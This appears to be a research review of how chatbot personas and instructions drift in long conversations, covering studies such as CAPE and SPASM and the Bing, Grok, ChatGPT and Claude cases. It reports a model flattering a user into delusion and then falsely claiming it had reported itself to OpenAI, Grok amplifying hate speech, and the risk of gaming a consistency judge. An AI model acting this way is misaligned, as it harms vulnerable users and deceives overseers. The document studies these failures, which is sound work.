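In some tests, a longer history makes a model's answers more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models two versions of a 120-item Big Five questionnaire. One showed the model each question alone, and the other kept all the earlier questions and the model's own answers in the context. They ran each version three times with small changes, such as a different order of answer options, and counted the questions on which all three runs agreed.

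When the options were reordered, GPT-4 Turbo's three runs agreed on 45% of questions without the history and 91% with it. The history raised agreement for most models under most kinds of change, but when the wording of the instructions changed, it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's agreement from 53% to 33%.

The history also changed the personality the answers described, especially in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models seem to have used their earlier answers as examples. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option every time. Models normally chose that option two or three times in 120. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

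These results are compatible with persona drift. *CAPE* measures whether repeated runs agree with each other, while drift is movement away from the assigned persona. A model that copies its earlier answers will be consistent whether or not those answers suited the persona. The kind of conversation history also matters. In *CAPE*, the history consists entirely of the model describing itself, much like the interviews in which Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas lasted longer than in task conversations.

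Sandhan and colleagues also tested 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played the characters, the history made them much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Agreement between runs rose from 35% to 51%, while the average error against the human ratings fell from 6.9 to 6.5, compared with 8.2 for random answers. All the models are old, but the distinction between consistency and accuracy applies to any model that learns from examples in its context.

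### How far a short instruction reaches

A persona can affect a model's voice, its beliefs about itself and its choices. In *Personascope*, a short system prompt telling GPT-4.1 to play Voldemort worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity. One of these measures is based on the model's answer when it is asked to step out of any character and say what it really is.

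This result may not hold when the prompts are adversarial. A reader's comment on the post points to other work that found a large difference between prompting and fine-tuning in that case. Berczi and colleagues also found the result only in models that take on personas readily. Claude Haiku 4.5, which adopted its personas less deeply, rarely refused to say who it was but often answered as the assistant.

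To test the model's beliefs, the researchers had it answer a programming question in character and then asked what it could know about Python, a language first released in 1991. A model fine-tuned to play Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels. It had extended the character's life story to explain its knowledge of Python, which goes further than adopting a tone of voice.

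Choices were the hardest to change. Besides their own personas, Berczi and colleagues tested two that had arisen elsewhere. One was Thor, a self-described AI that exposes threats to the AI community, which a model from the UK's AI Security Institute had adopted spontaneously. With a system prompt that waived ethical limits, that model called itself Thor in all eight samples but refused all 40 harmful requests. The other was Spiral, a mystical voice that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o. It scored 0.81 out of 1 for depth of adoption and also refused all 40 requests.

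Many combinations of model, persona and method produced a deep identity without changing behaviour, but none changed behaviour without producing the identity. Asking a companion who it is therefore tests the part of a persona that is easiest to produce. The tests were mostly short, so they don't show how long the voice, beliefs or choices last.

### Training a model to stay in character

If prompting mainly changes how a character speaks, training may change more than that. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play three kinds of people: a partner in open conversation, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a patient with one of 100 conditions such as depression or grief. When they used prompting alone, the characters were often inconsistent, even though they reminded the model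 of its role at every step and regenerated replies in which it forgot the role. For instance, simulated patients with depression tend to recover after a few kind words.

The researchers measured consistency in three ways. In each, a judge model labels two texts as consistent (*J* = 1) or inconsistent (*J* = 0). *P* is the persona instruction and *r*ₜ is the character's reply in turn *t*.

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the average of *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ) over all replies, or the share of replies that fit the persona.
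- Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies, from the second onwards, that contradict none of the earlier ones.
- Q&A consistency uses a set of questions about the persona. At each turn, the judge compares the answers implied by the conversation so far with the answers implied by *P*, and the score is the share that match.

Suppose a simulated patient's persona doesn't mention siblings. In the second of five replies she says she is an only child, and in the fourth she complains about her sister. All five replies fit the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 1. One of the four replies after the first contradicts an earlier reply, so line-to-line consistency is 0.75.

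Before training, the models more often showed the opposite pattern. As a conversation partner, Llama almost never contradicted itself (0.99 for line-to-line consistency), but more than a third of its replies didn't fit its assigned persona (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency). *CAPE* suggests the same pattern.

The training used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward:

1. The model plays its character in a whole conversation with another model.
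2. The judge gives each of the character's replies a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the persona.
3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that replies with high rewards become more likely.
4. The adjusted model produces new conversations, and the process repeats.

The model sees its own earlier replies, including any lapses, so it practises staying in character in the kind of transcript it will face in use. Training only on single replies or well-written examples wouldn't give it that practice. PPO did better in all three roles than supervised fine-tuning and another method that learns from a fixed set of examples. Consistency also stayed high as test conversations grew to as many as 60 turns.

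The paper's abstract says that inconsistency fell by "over 55%", while its results report gains in consistency. These gains must be relative, since adding 58.5 points to a score of 61.9 would give more than 100. The last two columns show what they imply:

| Role | Consistency before training | Reported gain | Implied consistency after | Implied fall in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.62 | 58.5% | 0.98 | 95% |
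| Student | 0.82 | 20.6% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 37.6% | 0.90 | 72% |

The starting scores come from a larger set of conversations than the final test, so the last two columns are approximate. Still, the abstract seems to understate the improvement.

A bigger concern is that the reward and the main test were the same measure. The targeted corrections for the simulated student had a similar advantage. A model could learn to raise the judge's score by working its persona into every line. A conversation partner who constantly mentions how optimistic he is would score well but be tiresome to talk to. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten conversations confirmed the improvement, but the raters often disagreed about what counts as consistent. The paper gives their average agreement as a kappa of 0.30 in one place and 0.06 in another, both low.

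### Changing the labels instead of the model

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tried to make simulated people more stable without training. The simulated people are clients who ask another model for advice on matters such as debt, legal trouble or anxiety. Luo and Laban suspected that clients lose their role partly because the transcript doesn't make clear enough which lines are their own.

Their system keeps a neutral record of which model wrote each line. Before a model replies, the system relabels the record, marking that model's own lines "self" and the other model's lines "partner". The words and their order stay the same.

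Echoing is when one side of a conversation starts to talk like the other. With an ordinary labelled transcript, human annotators found it in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. GPT-4o mini was the worst client, with echoing in at least 57% of its conversations with every partner. With the new labels, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. A judge model flagged between 3% and 24% of those conversations, but the annotators rejected every case.

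Such a large effect from a small change suggests that some role loss is confusion about who is speaking. Developers who use a chat interface may gain less from the change, because its "assistant" and "user" labels already separate a model's own messages from its partner's.

The effect on persona drift was much smaller. Luo and Laban asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answers. The new labels reduced drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, and for DeepSeek's motivations the reduction could have been due to chance. The conversations had at most 20 messages, and the test relied on the client's descriptions of itself, which tend to be the more stable side of a persona.

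How recognisable a client was also depended on which model played the adviser. The researchers matched each conversation to the one with the most similar client lines, then checked whether both used the same client persona. They did in 96% of cases when GPT-4o mini played both client and adviser, and in 50% when DeepSeek played the adviser. Matching at random would have been right in 2% of cases.

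A developer could use both relabelling and training, because relabelling makes clear which speaker the model is, while training makes the model better at being that speaker. *BRIDGE* adds a third option, which is to check before each reply that the character's behaviour, intentions and memories agree. This check could catch an inconsistency such as a forgetful detective recalling a vivid childhood memory.

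### Consistent with a prompt or like a person

People change during conversations, but most of these measures count change as failure. If a simulated patient feels a little less hopeless after half an hour of good counselling, her replies fit the original persona less well and her answers about her emotions move away from the first ones. The measures used by Abdulhai and colleagues and by Luo and Laban would both give her a lower score. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. A therapist in training needs a simulated patient who responds to good counselling but doesn't recover within a few messages.

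*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants with simulated users, has a more sensible rule. Its audit doesn't automatically count a reasoned change of mind as a contradiction or require a trait to appear in every conversation. Applying this rule is harder than comparing each line with a prompt, because the judge has to decide whether the conversation gave the character a good enough reason to change.

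AI companions face the same difficulty when their users' preferences change. Behnam and colleagues describe HorizonBench, a test in which users' preferences changed over time. All 25 models disproportionately chose the preference from before the change. A companion that does this stays consistent with what it first learned about the user, even though that information is out of date.

A character can be consistent but still unrealistic in ways its prompt doesn't cover. Behnam and colleagues cite a finding that demographics explain only 1.5% of the variance in how two people respond. A persona instruction that gives an age, a job and a home town therefore leaves almost all of the character's behaviour unspecified, and the model fills it in with its own defaults. OmniBehavior, another study they cite, tested models on records of real behaviour and found that the models converge on an average,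 agreeable person. Consistency scores would not reveal this, because an overly agreeable character doesn't contradict a prompt that doesn't mention temper.

Basing the persona on a real person's conversations only partly solves the problem. Behnam and colleagues had three AI systems write a persona from everything a user had told a companion. All three captured much of the person but also added traits that the user had never revealed. A model could follow such a persona for a hundred rounds and still misrepresent the user.

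## What companies did when chatbots strayed in long conversations

Companies that run chatbots have confirmed that long conversations cause problems in real use, and several have changed their products in response. Their statements are weaker evidence about whether the changes worked, because many announce a fix without any measurement of its effect, and nearly all the published figures come from the companies' own tests.

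### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, and some of them soon posted hostile or bizarre replies it had given. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these incidents, the chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter who had asked about its inner desires, and insisted that the reporter's marriage was loveless.

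Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for early users, traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could become repetitive or give answers that didn't fit the company's "designed tone". Microsoft suspected two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

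Two days later, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft justified the limits by reporting that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It gave no figures on how often the tone went wrong.

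The five-turn limit kept users out of the longest conversations without changing how the model behaved in them. Length also wasn't the only cause of bad behavior. According to *Is Bing too belligerent?*, an Associated Press report in Arab News, Bing became defensive after just a handful of questions about its past mistakes, which could happen within five turns.

Microsoft soon began to relax the limit, and by June 2023 it allowed 30 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* credits changes behind the scenes, including tags that helped the model track who had written what. This explanation is plausible, because Luo and Laban later reduced echoing between models with a similar change of labels, but it is second-hand and untested. By September, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin was saying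 that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit was mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation, in posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable.

### Grok and an instruction to match the thread

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In its apology, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, xAI said that outdated code had added instructions to the prompt and stayed active for 16 hours.

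Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. A third called for engaging replies, "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce views that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. In a passage quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI said that Grok prioritized consistency with the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

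Suppose a thread starts with a mildly hostile post about some group of people. A model that follows the second line will reply with some hostility of its own. That reply, and other users' answers in the same spirit, give Grok more hostility to reflect the next time someone calls on it. The model's replies get more hostile even though it obeys its prompt at every step.

If the instruction had been fading, Grok would have matched the thread less and less as it grew. A reminder would probably have made things worse by repeating the instruction that caused the problem. xAI fixed the problem by deleting the lines. Microsoft had described the same mirroring two years earlier as an unwanted behavior of its model, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to do it.

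This account depends on xAI's own diagnosis. The line about causing offence could have produced extreme posts without any loop. Separating the effects would require rerunning the same threads with each line removed in turn.

A few days later, xAI changed another prompt to stop its newer model, Grok 4, from giving its surname as Hitler. Willison quotes the addition, which tells the model not to trust the web or X about its own identity and to represent "the identity you already know". By then there were many reports about MechaHitler online, so a model that searched for itself could find its predecessor's worst posts and treat them as facts about itself. The earlier model's output returned to the context through web search instead of conversation history.

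### A million words with ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often such failures happened.

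This behaviour comes from training, so the system prompt's weakening influence can't fully explain its loss, just as it couldn't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured in therapy-like conversations.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over about three weeks, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him.

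Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed and released in research with MIT. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed how special he was, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

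These are overall shares, so they don't show whether the agreement grew. If they hold for the whole exchange, most of any growth must have come early, because a rate that climbed evenly from zero to 100% would average only 50%. The figures therefore fit a model that was too agreeable almost from the start at least as well as they fit one whose safeguards gradually weakened. A long conversation could still make steady agreement more harmful, since each endorsement gave Brooks a reason to make a bigger claim.

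Brooks broke free of his delusion with help from Google's Gemini, a chatbot that hadn't spent weeks endorsing his ideas. This fits a remark by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and correct themselves (Longreads, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, 2025). But Brooks had switched to a different model as well as a new conversation, so the case doesn't show which change helped.

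When Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it wrote that it was escalating the conversation and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Brooks no longer believed in the mathematics, but the model was still going along with his requests, now by claiming to have reported itself. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team, they replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him.

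Adler recommends honest answers about what the product can do, better-prepared support staff and proper use of the safety classifiers. Nolan reports that Adler also wants companies to encourage users to start new chats, which Microsoft had required in Bing.

### What OpenAI changed and what it measured

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to people in distress. The main changes that bear on long conversations are these:

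| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Result published with the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Suggests breaks during very long sessions | None |
| September 2025 | Sends some sensitive messages to a different model | None for long conversations |
| October 2025 | New version of the default model | Over 95% "reliability" in difficult long conversations |
| May 2026 | Training to recognise risk that builds up over time, and notes carried between conversations | Safe responses up by 50% (suicide and self-harm) and 16% (harm to others) in long conversations |

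*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) previewed the September change and cited tests in which OpenAI's reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system selects a model for each message and can switch temporarily in the middle of a chat. The new model still continues a conversation that another model helped write. In the investment-fund tests by Menon and colleagues, some models given such a history drifted further, so switching models doesn't guarantee that drift will stop.

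For the October update, OpenAI built a set of long conversations based on real situations, choosing those most likely to make a model fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on them, but it is unclear from the text whether the figure is a share of replies or of whole conversations. The difference is large, because a model that handles each risky message correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would handle 20 of them without a failure only 36% of the time.

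The same update raised the score on a test of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions from 27% to 93%. That probably exaggerates the improvement, because the company built the test around cases its existing models were getting wrong, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and this lowers the old model's score. Mental health clinicians provided a better comparison. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these comparisons breaks the results down by conversation length.

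The notes introduced in May 2026, called safety summaries, contain a few facts about an earlier danger sign, written by a separate model. ChatGPT has access to them for a limited time if a serious concern arises in a later conversation. They are somewhat like reminders, but they describe the user's situation instead of restating the model's instructions. In tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

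OpenAI reported these gains without the starting rates. But a rate that rose by 50% must have started at 67% or lower, because it can't exceed 100%. So before the update, the model gave the intended response in at most two thirds of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is far below the 95% announced seven months earlier, most likely because the new test was harder. It required the model to notice when an earlier message changed the meaning of a later request. A single reliability figure for "long conversations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the test involved.

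OpenAI warned in October that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. Georgetown Law criticised the company for this, for not describing in detail how it finds problem conversations, and for not committing to regular updates.

### Anthropic's reminder in long conversations

Anthropic took a more direct approach by repeating some of Claude's instructions. It gives its reason in its published system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two models from autumn 2025: "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." The prompts, collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, explain that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of a user's message, and that Claude should follow them if they are relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Without this explanation, Claude might think the user wrote the reminders.

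Copies of the reminder that users posted online repeat the system prompt's passage on wellbeing, which tells Claude not to encourage self-destructive behaviour. They also limit Claude's use of emojis and forbid it to open a reply with praise. The system prompt also warns about users who may be losing touch with reality, even when a conversation "begins with seemingly harmless thinking", a description that fits Brooks's case well.

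Anthropic's reminder resembles the reinjections that Leins and colleagues tested on a simulated student. Those reinjections slowed drift but did not stop it. The published prompts describe how the reminder works but include no figures on whether it kept Claude closer to its instructions.

Some users disliked the reminders. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* describes productive collaborations in which Claude turned critical once the reminders began. One user complained that every long conversation became a "meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". The article is a polemic and doesn't establish how common this was, but the complaint is believable, because a reminder about mania and self-criticism will seem out of place to someone who has spent three hours editing a novel, even if Claude is free to ignore it.

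Information about later versions of the reminder is less reliable. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, an unofficial account from 2026, describes a reminder that appears either when a conversation reaches a certain length or when a classifier flags something. The second trigger would not add the reminder to ordinary long conversations if the classifier is accurate.

Long conversations with Claude have also produced unexplained behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in May that users had complained that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. One interviewee suggested that a nearly full context might lead the model to wrap up the conversation, but said Anthropic would need to investigate.

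### Product practice in 2026

Companies still discover some problems only after people start using a model. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that internal testing wouldn't typically uncover sessions as long and intricate as those that had confused Bing. In July 2026, OpenAI described a similar experience with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the behavior it had seen, strengthened safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

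Users can now choose part of a chatbot's personality. Microsoft offered an early version in Bing, which let users switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. In a later published prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that people can set lasting preferences for tone and formatting and choose a writing style. These settings save users from repeating a request in every new chat, but offering them doesn't show that the chosen style lasts through a long conversation.

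Anthropic also keeps adjusting the default personality through the system prompt. Willison noted that by September 2026 it was asking Claude for short, focused answers and banning words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". He also found that Anthropic had removed the previous prompt's guidance letting Claude end a conversation with an abusive user.

Repeating instructions has become a standard software feature for developers. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, a guide to one such tool, shows how to insert a line such as "Stay focused on the original request" every few turns. The tool adds the line at the end of the context, partly to save money. Providers can store their processing of a context and reuse it up to the first change. If a developer inserts a line at the front of a 50,000-token conversation, the model has to process all 50,000 tokens again, but if the line goes at the end, the model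 has to process only that line.

Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents, recommends putting the persona, general rules and output format in the system prompt, and using reminders for constraints that the model tends to stop following. This is sensible for an agent with one troublesome rule, but a persona may need reminders too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the fictional characters they tested faded even though their descriptions stayed in the system prompt.

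Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, according to Willison's notes from July 2026. The company no longer recommends adding examples for its latest models, and it has found that long lists of prohibitions can make their results worse. Developers who follow this advice will have less text to repeat, but the advice doesn't establish how long a short prompt keeps working.

Repetition can also fail when the user does it by hand. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship, So I Asked It Why*, a developer describes an assistant that kept proposing to put off work until a later version, against a standing instruction. The developer retyped versions of the same correction, "There is no 1.5.7," for a month. When asked to search about six weeks of chats, the AI tool found more than a dozen such proposals. In five of those cases, the instruction was in the conversation.
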